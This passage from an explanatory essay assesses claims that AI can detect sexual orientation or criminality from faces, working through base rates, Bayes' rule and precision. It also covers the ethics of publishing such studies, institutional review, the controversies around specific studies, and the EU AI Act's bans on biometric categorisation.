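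People and models were weak on different kinds of questions. Before Kelly and colleagues removed the questions that people often got wrong, people were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and following step-by-step rules (76%). On the remaining questions, the models were least accurate on vision (83%) and most accurate on mathematics and rules (98%). The percentages come from different sets of questions, so only the order is comparable. More computing time for reasoning also did little to improve accuracy on vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced it for one of Google's models, the share of question groups it answered correctly every time fell by 42 percentage points for mathematics and rules, but only three for vision.

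The top five models still answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, while individual people got 90.8% right on the quarter of the final questions that they had attempted. This comparison is slightly biased in both directions. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, which counts against the models. They also kept only questions that at least three out of four people had got right, and then used the same people's answers to calculate the 90.8%, so a new group of people would probably score a little lower.

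*HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses in AI models. These results aren't evidence against a specialised face classifier, because a model can be bad at counting objects and still detect something real in a face. Nor does a classifier's success with faces show that AI models generally see better than people.

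## Work out what the accuracy means at real base rates

Most studies of whether people can recognise sexual orientation have used samples that were half gay and half straight, and an AUC likewise compares one gay person with one straight person. Applying a classifier to a real population is harder, because most people in it are straight and each of them could be wrongly labelled gay.

The Conversation's *Debunking the ‘gaydar’ myth* (2017), by the psychologist William Cox, gives an example. In the studies where half the people being judged were gay, participants were right about 60% of the time. Suppose participants are equally accurate with gay and straight people, and judge 100 people of whom five are gay. They identify three of the five, but they call 38 of the 95 straight people gay. Of the 41 people they call gay, 93% are straight.

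The 60% figure correctly shows that people do better than guessing. The error is to treat it as the chance that someone who seems gay is gay, though Cox describes the problem as a mathematical error in the earlier studies.

The example also assumes that people don't become more cautious when they know that gay people are rare, and there is some evidence for this. Olivola and Todorov's *Fooled by First Impressions* (2010) used more than a million guesses about strangers from a popular website and an online experiment. As Leuner summarises it, people assumed that about 90% of the population was heterosexual, but labelled only 60% of the people in the photographs heterosexual.

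### Bayes' rule

The base rate, $p$, and two other numbers determine the precision. The *sensitivity*, $s$, is the share of people with the trait whom the model flags. The *false positive rate*, $f$, is the share of people without the trait whom it flags.

In a population of $N$ people, $Np$ have the trait and the model flags $Nps$ of them. Another $N(1-p)$ don't have it, and the model flags $N(1-p)f$ of those. Precision is the first group of flagged people divided by everyone flagged, and $N$ cancels out:

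$$\text{precision} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

This is Bayes' rule. Gelman and colleagues apply it to a population that is 4% gay, with a classifier that is right about 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people:

$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.9}{0.04 \times 0.9 + 0.96 \times 0.1} \approx 27\%$$

Nearly three quarters of the people the classifier flags are straight. For most of the people it flags to be gay, its false positive rate would have to be below $ps/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the proportion of people who are gay and $s$ is the proportion of gay people it correctly flags. Even a classifier that found every gay person would need a false positive rate below about 4.2%.

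It is often easier to work with odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1 - \text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{s}{f}$$

The first fraction on the right describes the population, and the second describes how strong the model's evidence is. In a half-and-half sample the first fraction is 1, so the precision depends only on the model.

### One thousand men

Kosinski and Wang use a simulated group of 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay, to illustrate the problem. The model's AUC is 91%, roughly what they reported for men with five pictures each. It ranks the men by score, and the user decides how many to flag. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts. For example, if the user flags the top 100, the sensitivity is 47/70 and the false positive rate is 53/930.

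| Men flagged | Gay | Straight | Precision | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 47 | 53 | 47% | 67% | 5.7% |
| Top 30 | 23 | 7 | 77% | 33% | 0.75% |
| Top 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 13% | 0.11% |

A stricter cut-off makes the list more reliable but misses more gay men. A random list of 100 men would include about seven gay men, so the model does nearly seven times as well. Kosinski and Wang point out that even a perfect model would include 30 straight men in a list of 100, because there are only 70 gay men to find.

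In a half-and-half sample, the cut-off that flags the top 100 would have a precision of 0.67/(0.67 + 0.057), or about 92%. The model's error rates are the same in both populations, so precision falls from 92% to 47% only because the population has changed.

### Lower base rates

The 7% is probably too high for many of the populations on which someone might use such a model. The Office for National Statistics' *Sexual orientation, UK* (2025) reports that 2.9% of men in the UK identified as gay in 2024 and another 1.1% as bisexual. Among people aged 65 and over, only 1.2% identified as lesbian, gay or bisexual.

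American figures look higher, mostly because they cover more identities. Gallup's *LGBTQ+ Identification Holds at 9% in U.S.* reports that 9% of adults identified as LGBTQ+ in 2025. More than half of that group are bisexual, and between 1% and 2% of all adults describe themselves as gay. Fox News reports a Gallup figure of 5.6% for men, which also combines all LGBTQ+ identities.

Suppose the sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same while the base rate falls to 3% or 1%:

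| Cut-off from the simulation | Precision at 7% | At 3% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 47% | 27% | 11% |
| Top 30 | 77% | 57% | 31% |
| Top 10 | 90% | 79% | 55% |

With the first cut-off and a base rate of 1%, the model would flag about seven gay men and 56 straight men in every thousand. The bottom row is much less certain than it looks, because its false positive rate is based on just one straight man whom the model wrongly flagged. If it had wrongly flagged two, the 55% would be 38%.

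The calculation also assumes that the model makes mistakes at the same rates in the new population. That is doubtful for pensioners, who may dress and pose differently from the people on a dating site.

No single base rate is right for every purpose. The ONS question measures how people identify, and ONS says it wasn't designed for detailed studies of attraction or behaviour. Someone trying to expose men who hide their orientation would be targeting many who don't call themselves gay in surveys, so 7% may be reasonable under a broader definition. But Wang and Kosinski's labels came from men who openly sought male partners, and sensitivity could be much lower for men who hide their orientation. An evaluator should say which definition the base rate uses, check that it matches the label, and give the precision for several plausible base rates.

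### Lower accuracy

The simulation also uses the model's best result. With only one picture of each man, the model's AUC is 81%, and Leuner's replication got 68%. We can calculate the effect on precision by keeping the base rate at 7% and choosing a cut-off that still flags 5.7% of straight men.

An AUC doesn't determine the sensitivity at a particular cut-off, so we need an assumption about the scores. As before, assume that the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of the same width, with averages $d$ standard deviations apart. A cut-off that flags 5.7% of straight men lies 1.58 standard deviations above their average, so

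$$s = \Phi(d - 1.58), \qquad d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses $\Phi$, turning a share of the bell curve back into a distance. For an AUC of 81%, $d$ is 1.24 and the sensitivity is $\Phi(-0.34)$, or about 37%. The precision is then

$$\frac{0.07 \times 0.37}{0.07 \times 0.37 + 0.93 \times 0.057} \approx 33\%$$

| Source of the AUC for men | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
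|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski, five pictures | 91% | 62% | 45% |
| Wang and Kosinski, one picture | 81% | 37% | 33% |
| Leuner, three pictures | 78% | 31% | 29% |
| Leuner, one picture | 68% | 18% | 19% |
| Upper limit in the anonymous reanalysis | 57% | 9% | 11% |

The first row is a check on the assumption, and its 45% is close to the 47% in the simulation. The assumption still matters because precision depends on the few people with the highest scores, while AUC describes the whole ranking. If gay men's scores were spread 50% more widely than straight men's, an AUC of 81% would give a precision of about 40% instead of 33%.

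The last row uses the reanalysis in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*. If that were the model's true performance, we would learn almost nothing from it flagging a man, since 7% of men are gay anyway. Wang and Kosinski had added a little random noise to the released file to protect people's anonymity. They said this might make the results "minimally different", which can't account for a drop from 81% to 57%. But the reshuffling may have caused the drop, so the row is best read as a worst case.

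### Scores that look like probabilities

Kosinski and Wang describe their model as giving each person a probability of being gay. A logistic regression bases its probabilities on the mix of people in its training data. Leuner, for instance, trained his models on equal numbers of gay and straight people. A user could easily misread a score of 0.90 as a 90% chance in a population with a different mix.

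Even if a score of 0.90 is exactly right for a half-and-half sample, it means odds of 9 to 1 there. In a population that is 7% gay, the odds become

$$9 \times \frac{0.07}{0.93} \approx 0.68$$

which is a probability of about 40%. At a base rate of 3%, it is 22%. Gelman and colleagues see nothing wrong with training on a half-and-half sample, provided that someone makes this adjustment before using the model as a classifier. The ranking stays the same, so the AUC gives no warning if they forget.

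### A 4.39% chance of being a criminal

Wu and Zhang used Bayes' rule to calm people who were alarmed by their study of criminality. They took a sensitivity of 89%, a false positive rate of 7% and a Chinese crime rate of 0.36%:

$$\frac{0.89 \times 0.0036}{0.89 \times 0.0036 + 0.07 \times 0.9964} \approx 4.39\%$$

The arithmetic is correct, and it answers the journalist's suggestion that nine out of ten men the model flagged would break the law. But all three inputs are questionable.

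The 89% that Wu and Zhang use as the model's sensitivity seems to be its overall accuracy, 89.51%. With 730 "criminals" and 1,126 others, that accuracy and a false positive rate of 7% imply a sensitivity of about 84%. This mistake hardly matters, because correcting it only lowers the answer to about 4.2%.

The crime rate matters much more. A crime rate usually counts a year's offences in a whole population, including women and children. The right base rate for Bayes' rule is the share of men in the tested population who would be labelled "criminal", which could be several times higher. If it were 3%, the precision would be 28%.

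The most serious problem is that the sensitivity and false positive rate come from comparing police pictures with web pictures. If the model had learned only to tell these sources apart, it would flag criminals and other men equally often in a set of pictures from one source. Then $s$ would equal $f$, and the precision would equal the base rate, 0.36%. Applying Bayes' rule doesn't reveal this problem, because the calculation assumes the error rates are correct. Bowyer and colleagues' own classifier labelled 63% of the people in a new collection as criminals. With a false positive rate that high and the same 89% sensitivity, the precision would be about 0.5%.

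So the true precision could be far above or below 4.39%, and the two decimal places are misleading. A low precision is not necessarily reassuring either. By Wu and Zhang's own figures, screening a million men would flag about 3,200 criminals and 70,000 innocent men.

### Calling everyone straight

Some critics of Wang and Kosinski used base rates to make a different argument. If 7% of men are gay, a program that calls every man straight is right 93% of the time, which beats the model's 91%.

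Kosinski and Wang concede too much by accepting this comparison, because the 93% is an accuracy and the 91% is an AUC. We can get a comparable number by counting the mistakes in their simulation. Flagging the 100 men ranked most likely to be gay wrongly flags 53 straight men and misses 23 gay men, so 76 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, which is an accuracy of 92.4%.

| Rule | Mistakes per 1,000 men | Accuracy |
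|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 70 | 93.0% |
| Flag the top 100 | 76 | 92.4% |
| Flag the top 30 | 54 | 94.6% |
| Flag the top 10 | 62 | 93.8% |

The model loses to the trivial rule at one cut-off and beats it at the other two.

Their main reply is that raw accuracy is the wrong measure, and they are right. In their example, a disease affects one person in 100 and a test for it is 99% accurate. Calling everyone healthy is also 99% accurate, but it finds no patients. The test finds nearly all of them, and about half of the people it flags are ill, which is 50 times the rate in the population. Both methods have the same accuracy because a missed patient and a false alarm count equally as errors.

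The same point weakens one of Olivola and Todorov's conclusions. They found that people judging strangers from appearance were generally less accurate than they would have been by ignoring the pictures and relying on base rates. Relying on base rates makes sense for someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible. But people can be less accurate than base-rate guessing and still get some information from a face, just as the model does when it flags the top 100.

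Kosinski and Wang recommend AUC as one of the better measures. It is better for showing whether a model has found a signal, but a study should also report precision.

### Measurement out of context

Gelman and colleagues see the half-and-half sample as part of a wider problem, which they call "the fallacy of decontextualized measurement". Researchers turn a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question, set the base rate to 50% and remove the social setting. Each step makes the experiment look more scientific but makes its results harder to apply elsewhere.

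They argue that "gaydar" originally meant gay people's ability to recognise each other in places where they had to stay hidden from everyone else. They relied on voice, dress, posture and conversation as well as faces, and many of the signals were deliberate. People on the dating site Wang and Kosinski used also wanted others to know whom they were looking for, and the gay men in the Facebook test had liked pages such as "I love being gay". A model that recognises such men may be detecting signals they sent on purpose.

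The setting can affect all three inputs to Bayes' rule. The base rate is much higher in a gay bar than in an office. If 80% of the men in the bar are gay, and the simulation's first cut-off works as well there, 98% of the men it flags will be gay. But men may also present themselves differently in the two places, which would change the sensitivity and the false positive rate, so rates measured on one website may not apply in other settings.

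Gelman and colleagues say that neither Wang and Kosinski's study nor an earlier one with student judges suggests that most people flagged in the general population would be gay. That holds at many cut-offs but not all. In the simulation, 23 of the 30 men ranked most likely to be gay were gay. By the bell-curve formula, even the one-picture model could reach a precision of about 56% at a base rate of 7%, but it would have to flag only the top 1.3% of men and would miss nine out of ten gay men.

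Their suggestions for better experiments are practical:

- Repeat the human tests with a realistic mixture, in which only 4% of the photographs show gay people.
- Add a third answer, "unsure", for people near the cut-off.
- Test on straight people alone, which measures the false positive rate directly.
- Run the same method on other pairs of groups, such as the users of two straight dating sites. If it separates those nearly as well, an AUC of 81% for gay and straight men is less remarkable.

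The test on straight people needs a large sample, because the most useful cut-offs have very low false positive rates. A researcher would need pictures of about 4,600 straight men to measure a rate of 0.75% to within 0.25 percentage points.

### Low precision and real danger

Low precision doesn't refute a claim of superhuman perception. Suppose the violinist model finds 95% of professional violinists and wrongly flags only 5% of other people, which corresponds to an AUC of about 99%. If one person in 10,000 is a professional violinist, only about one in 530 of the people the model flags will be a professional violinist. The model would be useless for finding violinists in a crowd, but it might still detect something in their faces that people cannot.

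A model with low precision can still be harmful. Kosinski and Wang note that some countries punish same-gender sexual behaviour with death. Suppose the police in such a country ran the simulated model on 100,000 men, 7% of them gay, and flagged the 10,000 with the highest scores. About 4,700 of the flagged men would be gay, compared with 700 if the police had picked 10,000 men at random. A lower base rate makes the list less precise but increases the model's advantage over picking at random. At a base rate of 1%, with the same cut-off score, flagged men would be more than ten times as likely to be gay as men picked at random.

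The police could also combine the list with other information, such as the websites a man visits. Suppose a second clue were ten times as common among gay men as among straight men, and unrelated to the face score within each group. A flagged man who also had that clue would have about a 90% chance of being gay. If the police acted on the list without checking further, the 5,300 straight men on it would be in danger too.

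## Decide whether to publish, and what

After the tests, an evaluator has a fair idea of how much of the claim the evidence supports. But whether to publish depends on more than whether the claim is true.

If the claim is true, publishing may help people who want to use the method against the group it identifies. Bowyer and colleagues mention a smart camera that the Chinese company Hikvision marketed as able to tell Uyghurs from Han Chinese. The Uyghurs are a minority in a long conflict with the Chinese government, so such a camera is more dangerous to them if it works well.

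If the claim is false, publishing it may persuade someone to buy and trust a useless tool. Bowyer and colleagues worry about employers as well as the police. Some companies already use personality-profiling software in the first round of hiring, and an employer worried about staff theft would be an obvious customer for a criminality detector.

Not publishing can also do harm. If the claim is true, the people at risk get no warning, while anyone who has discovered the method privately can go on using it. If it's false, companies can go on selling products that nobody has tested. Clare Garvie of Georgetown University says in *Why Stanford Researchers Tried to Create a ‘Gaydar’ Machine* (The New York Times, 2017) that researchers have replicated few of the claims made for this kind of facial analysis.

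It therefore helps to ask who would learn something new from the paper, and what they could do with it.

### Wang and Kosinski's reasons

Kosinski told The New York Times that he wanted to draw attention to a risk that few people seemed to worry about. An Israeli start-up was selling a service that it claimed could predict terrorist tendencies from faces, and Chinese companies were working on software to predict who might break the law. He considered testing whether faces reveal atheism before settling on sexual orientation.

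In their author note, Kosinski and Wang say the results disturbed them and they spent a long time deciding whether to publish. They argue that governments and companies already had such tools, while the public and lawmakers did not know about them. They also say they gave no advantage to anyone who wants to invade people's privacy, because they used free software, public pictures and standard methods. Kosinski (2017), in *A Word from the Coauthor about a Recent Peer-Reviewed Study*, says he and Wang exposed an existing risk "but played no part in creating it".

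The evidence that such tools were already in use is weaker than this suggests. The author note cites news articles and patents. A patent shows that someone wanted to protect an idea, but not that the product works or that anyone has used it on gay people. Wang and Kosinski didn't test any of the commercial products they warned about. They trained their own classifier on the output of an academic face-recognition network, which shows that a company could build such a tool but isn't evidence that any company had.

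Their point about ordinary methods is stronger, but it doesn't show that the paper was useless to a hostile government. A competent team could have repeated the work without reading the paper. But many police forces wouldn't have known it was worth trying, and a published accuracy of 91% gives them reason to think it might be.

Kosinski had some reason to think that a warning would work. In 2013, he published a study showing that people's Facebook "likes" reveal private traits, and within weeks Facebook stopped making likes public by default. But Facebook could hide likes by changing a setting, and nobody can do that for faces. Kosinski and Wang accept this, and think even the best privacy laws will sometimes fail, so the safety of gay people will depend on tolerance and the protection of human rights. That seems reasonable, but people can campaign for tolerance without knowing how accurate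 a face classifier is. The warning is more useful to those who can do something specific, such as a dating site that could make its profiles harder to copy or a legislature that could ban the practice.

### GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign

In September 2017, two LGBTQ advocacy groups, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, condemned the study in a joint statement. *GLAAD and HRC Denounce Study Claiming Artificial Intelligence Can Determine if You're* (Towle, 2017) reprints much of it. The groups asked Stanford and the media to expose the research as dangerous and flawed. They objected that it left out everyone who wasn't white and covered only people who were openly gay and willing to post their picture on a dating site.

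Their criticism that the study hadn't been peer reviewed was wrong. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had already reviewed and accepted it.

Inside Higher Ed reports that GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign took part in a conference call with the researchers and Stanford representatives months before the study became public, and warned them against overstating the results. According to PinkNews' *Artificial Intelligence that can tell if you’re gay is ‘dangerous and flawed’* (2017), the groups said that nobody followed up and that the flaws remained. The researchers complained that the groups showed them the statement before releasing it but left them no time to respond. Advance notice is much more useful if the recipients can still change something, such as the title, the sample or the claims about hormones.

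GLAAD's Jim Halloran said that technology "cannot identify someone's sexual orientation". In the same statement, Ashland Johnson of the Human Rights Campaign asked readers to imagine a brutal regime using the research to persecute people it believed to be gay. The researchers were wrong to reply that these couldn't both be true, because a regime can persecute people with a tool that doesn't work if it believes the tool works.

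Halloran's flat denial is still a problem. The evidence suggests that photographs do carry some signal, even if it's mostly eyeliner and camera angles, and a man hiding his orientation in a country where being gay is dangerous could be harmed by hearing that he has nothing to worry about. Halloran went on to describe the result better, saying that the software had found a pattern among a small group of openly gay white people on dating sites who look similar.

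Inside Higher Ed also quotes the sociologist Philip Cohen, who didn't think the topic was off limits. He would have liked the paper to include a promise by its authors not to help anyone use the work to identify people without their consent. Researchers would give up almost nothing by making such a promise.

### Todorov and Pasquale

Alexander Todorov, a psychologist who studies first impressions and co-wrote the eyeshadow survey, objects that studies like this make physiognomy respectable again. Bowyer and colleagues quote his book *Face Value*, where he calls the new claims "almost as exaggerated" as those of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, including Todorov, write that Wu and Zhang's work on criminality had seemed well outside the mainstream in late 2016. Less than a year later, a respected journal accepted a Stanford professor's paper on sexual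 orientation, and they felt they had to answer it.

They also disagree about what to warn the public about. Privacy International's *Questions continue about study claiming that AI can infer sexual orientation* summarises their essay as arguing that the privacy concerns have less to do with AI than with mass surveillance. On this view, a government that can photograph and track everyone is dangerous to gay people whether or not it can infer their sexuality from their faces. The face classifier could still do harm by making a large collection of photographs more useful to such a government.

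In *When Machine Learning Is Facially Invalid*, the law professor Pasquale (2018) goes further. He thinks that some research is best not pursued, and that inferring people's traits from their faces might be an example. One of his reasons is that fixing the flaws in these studies might require more surveillance, because researchers would need larger and more representative collections of faces, together with details of people's health, education and surroundings.

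He also argues that using the method in criminal law would violate the rule of law even if it were right every time, because the police owe a suspect a plausible account of why they are investigating, and a high score from an unexplained formula isn't one. If face shape has no causal link to crime, it is "creepy" to base policy on the correlation. If changing someone's face could reduce their risk of offending, the state would have a reason to control what people look like.

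These are good reasons to stop police from using such a system, but weaker reasons to stop research, unless the research makes its use much more likely. Bowyer and colleagues produced some of the best evidence against criminality detectors by building one to show how it fails. A rule against all such research would have prevented that experiment too.

### The ethics review

Wang and Kosinski stated on the first page of their manuscript that Stanford's institutional review board, which approves research on people, had approved the study. After the public criticism began, Shinobu Kitayama, one of the journal's editors, told The Outline that an ethical review was under way (*That study on artificially intelligent “gaydar” is now under ethical review*). But the American Psychological Association, which publishes the journal, told The New York Times that it had only added a step involving paperwork,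 and denied that this was an "ethical review" prompted by the uproar.

KQED reports that, because the photographs were sensitive, the association wanted to confirm that the Stanford board had vetted the study. The researchers sent in their documents, and by 19 September 2017 the study had passed. This shows that the board had approved the study, but the association wasn't checking the data or deciding whether publication was wise.

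Stanford's board probably didn't decide that either. PERVADE's *The study has been approved by the IRB* (2017), an essay by a data ethics research team, explains that American review boards protect the people who take part in a study. Under federal rules, they should not consider the long-term effects of applying a study's findings. A board could reasonably conclude that an anonymous copy of a public photograph added no risk for the person in it. Protecting the people with the most to fear from the study was outside the board's job because they weren't in it.

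Approval by a review board therefore settles one question but leaves the larger one open. Someone other than the board has to consider that question, ideally before the data are collected. The obvious candidates are the researchers, their funder, the journal and representatives of the group at risk.

### Consent for dating photographs

Wang and Kosinski copied pictures from more than 75,000 dating profiles without asking the people in them, who had made the pictures public to meet partners. *Is this research ethical?*, a post on the computer security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that researchers aren't free to use pictures however they like just because they are public. British courts have held that even a photograph taken in a public street can violate someone's privacy. The post also gives the example of a Catholic woman who may object to researchers using her medical records to study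 contraceptives, even if nobody could identify her. Dating-site users might likewise object to appearing in a study of what makes people gay.

LGBTQ Institute's *LGBT groups denounce 'dangerous' AI that uses your face to guess sexuality* notes that the researchers didn't disclose which site they had used. That helps protect the users' identities, but it also leaves them no practical way to find out whether they are in the data and ask to be removed.

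Asking for consent would have made the study smaller and perhaps less representative. The laboratory study of politics had 591 volunteers, while the dating-site sample had 14,776 people. But volunteers can sit for standardised pictures, which a scraped collection can't provide, so the smaller sample may be more useful for testing a claim about face shape. Even if all 14,776 people had consented, they couldn't have done so on behalf of the people on whom someone might later use the method.

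### The Harrisburg press release

In 2020, Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software to predict whether someone was a criminal from a picture of their face. In a press release quoted by Bowyer and colleagues, the university said the software could do this "with 80 percent accuracy and with no racial bias" and was meant to help the police prevent crime. The researchers were two professors and a PhD student who had served in the New York police, according to iTnews' *Scientists want 'Minority Report' pre-crime face recognition AI stopped*.

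Neither promise means much as it stands. If the software is right about 80% of criminals and 80% of everyone else, and 3% of the people it scans are criminals, then only 11% of those it flags will be criminals:

$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.8}{0.03 \times 0.8 + 0.97 \times 0.2} \approx 11\%$$

"No racial bias" could mean that the software is equally accurate for each race, but equal accuracy isn't enough if the labels are biased. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups are thieves, and the police arrest half of the thieves in the first group and a quarter of those in the second. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would be 100% accurate for both groups, but it would flag 5% of the first group and 2.5% of the second, even though both groups have the same share of thieves.

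The university took down the press release at the request of the faculty involved and posted a statement saying the faculty were updating the paper to address concerns. According to IFLScience, the university added that research done there doesn't necessarily reflect its views.

The press release had also said that the paper would appear in a book series from Springer, a major scientific publisher. The Coalition for Critical Technology wrote an open letter asking Springer to withdraw it, and VentureBeat counted more than 1,000 signatures from researchers and others. The coalition argued that data from the criminal justice system are too biased for this purpose, whatever the method. Separately, in a passage reprinted by Legal IT Insider, it argued that publication by a major company would be a significant step towards "legitimation and application" of the research. It also wanted Springer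 to condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality and to admit that it had encouraged such work in the past.

Springer Nature replied that it had never accepted the paper. The researchers had submitted it for a volume of conference proceedings, and the series editor had decided to reject it after peer review, before the letter appeared. The review process seems to have worked in this case, but the press office had already announced the result. A university can avoid this by not announcing such a result until outsiders can read the paper and check the method.

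### Wu and Zhang's regrets

Wu and Zhang say they were surprised that the media noticed their study, which they had meant only for academic discussion. In their reply to critics, they regret their use of two words. They chose criminality because they thought it would be an easy test case, but now agree that the word should have been in quotation marks, with a warning about possible bias in the data. They used "physiognomy" as the closest English translation of *mian xiang xue*, a Chinese folk practice of face reading, without realising how the word sounds to English-speaking academics.

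The main problem was the claim, although better wording would have helped. According to the abstract, the classifiers "empirically establish the validity of automated face-induced inference on criminality". Putting "criminality" in quotation marks wouldn't have made that true, because the model compared police pictures with web pictures.

The publicity may have damaged the research too. Wu and Zhang admit that their sample was small, and say the attention might have ended their hopes of getting more pictures of convicted men. If they had published a more modest paper, they might have been able to run a better test.

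### Options between publishing everything and nothing

Researchers can combine most of these options.

| Option | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Preregister: publish the plan before analysing the data | Readers, from a result chosen because it looked best | Some flexibility; and a plan can contain a confound |
| Get an outside audit before release | Everyone, from mistakes that a second team would catch | Money and delay |
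| Withhold the trained model | People on whom others might use it | Outsiders can't test the unchanged model |
| Withhold or alter the data | People in the pictures | Outsiders can't check labels, sources or confounds |
| Describe the result as a fact about photographs | Readers and officials, from believing too much | Less attention, even for a justified warning |
| Publish failed replications | Buyers and targets of tools that don't work | Readers may mistake a badly run replication for a refutation |
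| Don't run the study | People who would have been in it, and perhaps the wider group | Existing products may go untested |

Preregistration matters most for small studies. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of the violinist model, with different rules for which pictures to keep, and tests each on 100 violinists and 100 other people. Even if the pictures contain no signal, chance will typically move each AUC about four points above or below 50%. If the 20 results are independent, the best will average about 58%. With roughly 3,700 people in each group, as in Wang and Kosinski's study, the best of 20 would average only about 51%.

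So luck of this kind can't explain an AUC of 81%. But a rule for choosing pictures can also favour one result systematically, however large the sample. The anonymous psychologist quoted in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* complains that Wang and Kosinski analysed only about half of the images they had scraped, and alleges that their selection seemed designed to produce good results. Nobody has proved this. If Wang and Kosinski had put their rule on record before anyone saw the results, readers could check whether they had followed it.

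An outside audit would have been better still. That complaint appeared in 2024, more than six years after the journal accepted the paper. An auditor could have checked the paper's sample counts against the original files before publication, probably in a day or two. The American Psychological Association took an extra step over the ethics documents in 2017 and could have asked for this check at the same time.

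PERVADE gives Kosinski credit for not releasing the classifier as an open-source tool. Wang and Kosinski did release anonymised data and code, under terms that *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* reproduces. Other researchers may use the files only to replicate Studies 1 and 2, and some variables are missing, including the positions of the facial landmarks. Removing these positions makes sense because they might help someone recognise a person in the data. But Study 3, the best evidence that the signal lies in the shape of the face, was based on the landmarks, so outsiders can't recheck it with the released files.

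A secure audit would avoid much of this trade-off. The university could keep the pictures and the model on its own computers, let an approved team run its tests there, and release only the scores. The team could also bring new photographs for an out-of-distribution test without getting a copy of the model. This is more work than posting a file online, but it better protects both the people in the pictures and the people at risk from the model.

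In *Responsible Dissemination in Sexual Orientation Research*, De Block and Conix (2022) argue for restrictions on applied studies of what makes people gay, or at least on how researchers share the findings. Computer security has a similar, well-known practice in which someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, waits for a repair and then publishes. This method suits faces less well because there is no equivalent repair for a face. Private notice could still give a dating site time to stop people from copying its pictures in bulk, or give LGBTQ groups time to prepare advice.

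The wording is the easiest thing to change, and I expect changing it would prevent a good deal of harm. Pasquale says researchers may report that a classifier sorted some percentage of the faces in its dataset, but shouldn't present it as a classifier for everyone until they know how the dataset relates to everyone. For Wang and Kosinski, that might mean a title such as "A model can often tell which of two American dating-site photographs shows a gay man". The abstract could give the 81% for one picture before the 91% for five, along with the precision at a realistic base rate. Jonathan Metzl of Vanderbilt University told The New York Times that the headlines had made the method sound "almost like an X-ray". A plainer title wouldn't have prevented all of those headlines, but it would have given careful journalists accurate wording to copy.

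Failed replications deserve as much publicity and scrutiny as successful ones. Suppose 20 teams look for a signal that doesn't exist, using the usual 5% limit on false alarms. On average, one team will seem to find one. If only that team publishes, the literature will contain its positive study and none of the 19 negative ones.

Finally, a researcher who worries about commercial tools can test those tools instead of building a new one. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* mentions a start-up that already offers facial profiling to companies and governments. An evaluator could send it standardised photographs of consenting volunteers and publish how often it was right. Buyers would learn if the tool failed, and the public would be warned if it worked, without anyone creating another classifier. The company might refuse to take part, and buyers should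 know that too.

### Law and company rules

The European Union has dealt with some of this by banning uses rather than research. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits systems that categorise individuals from their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban covers selling such a system as well as using it, and applies regardless of how accurate the system is.

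The ban doesn't cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data, for example to check that a collection of faces represents different ethnic groups fairly. It also allows some categorising of biometric data in law enforcement. Because the ban concerns biometric data, it might not cover a system that inferred someone's politics only from their clothes. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, published the same month, give examples of what it covers, such as sorting social media users by the sexual orientation or political views assumed from the faces in their photographs. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

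The same article bans relying solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime. The ban would very probably cover software like Harrisburg's, which used only a picture of the face. It doesn't apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a police force could combine a face score with other information and argue that the ban doesn't apply.

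Breaking either ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service only for scientific research. A European team could therefore repeat Wang and Kosinski's study without breaking the Act, although EU data protection law also restricts the use of data about sexual orientation.

AI companies also have rules. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit classifying people by their biometric data to infer sensitive attributes, and predicting crime solely from personal traits or profiling. Such rules are harder to enforce than to write. Some image generators refuse to guess whether someone is gay but will edit a face to look gay. The rules also bind only a company's own customers. Wang and Kosinski used a free face-recognition network and a logistic regression, so no AI company's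 usage policy would have stopped them.
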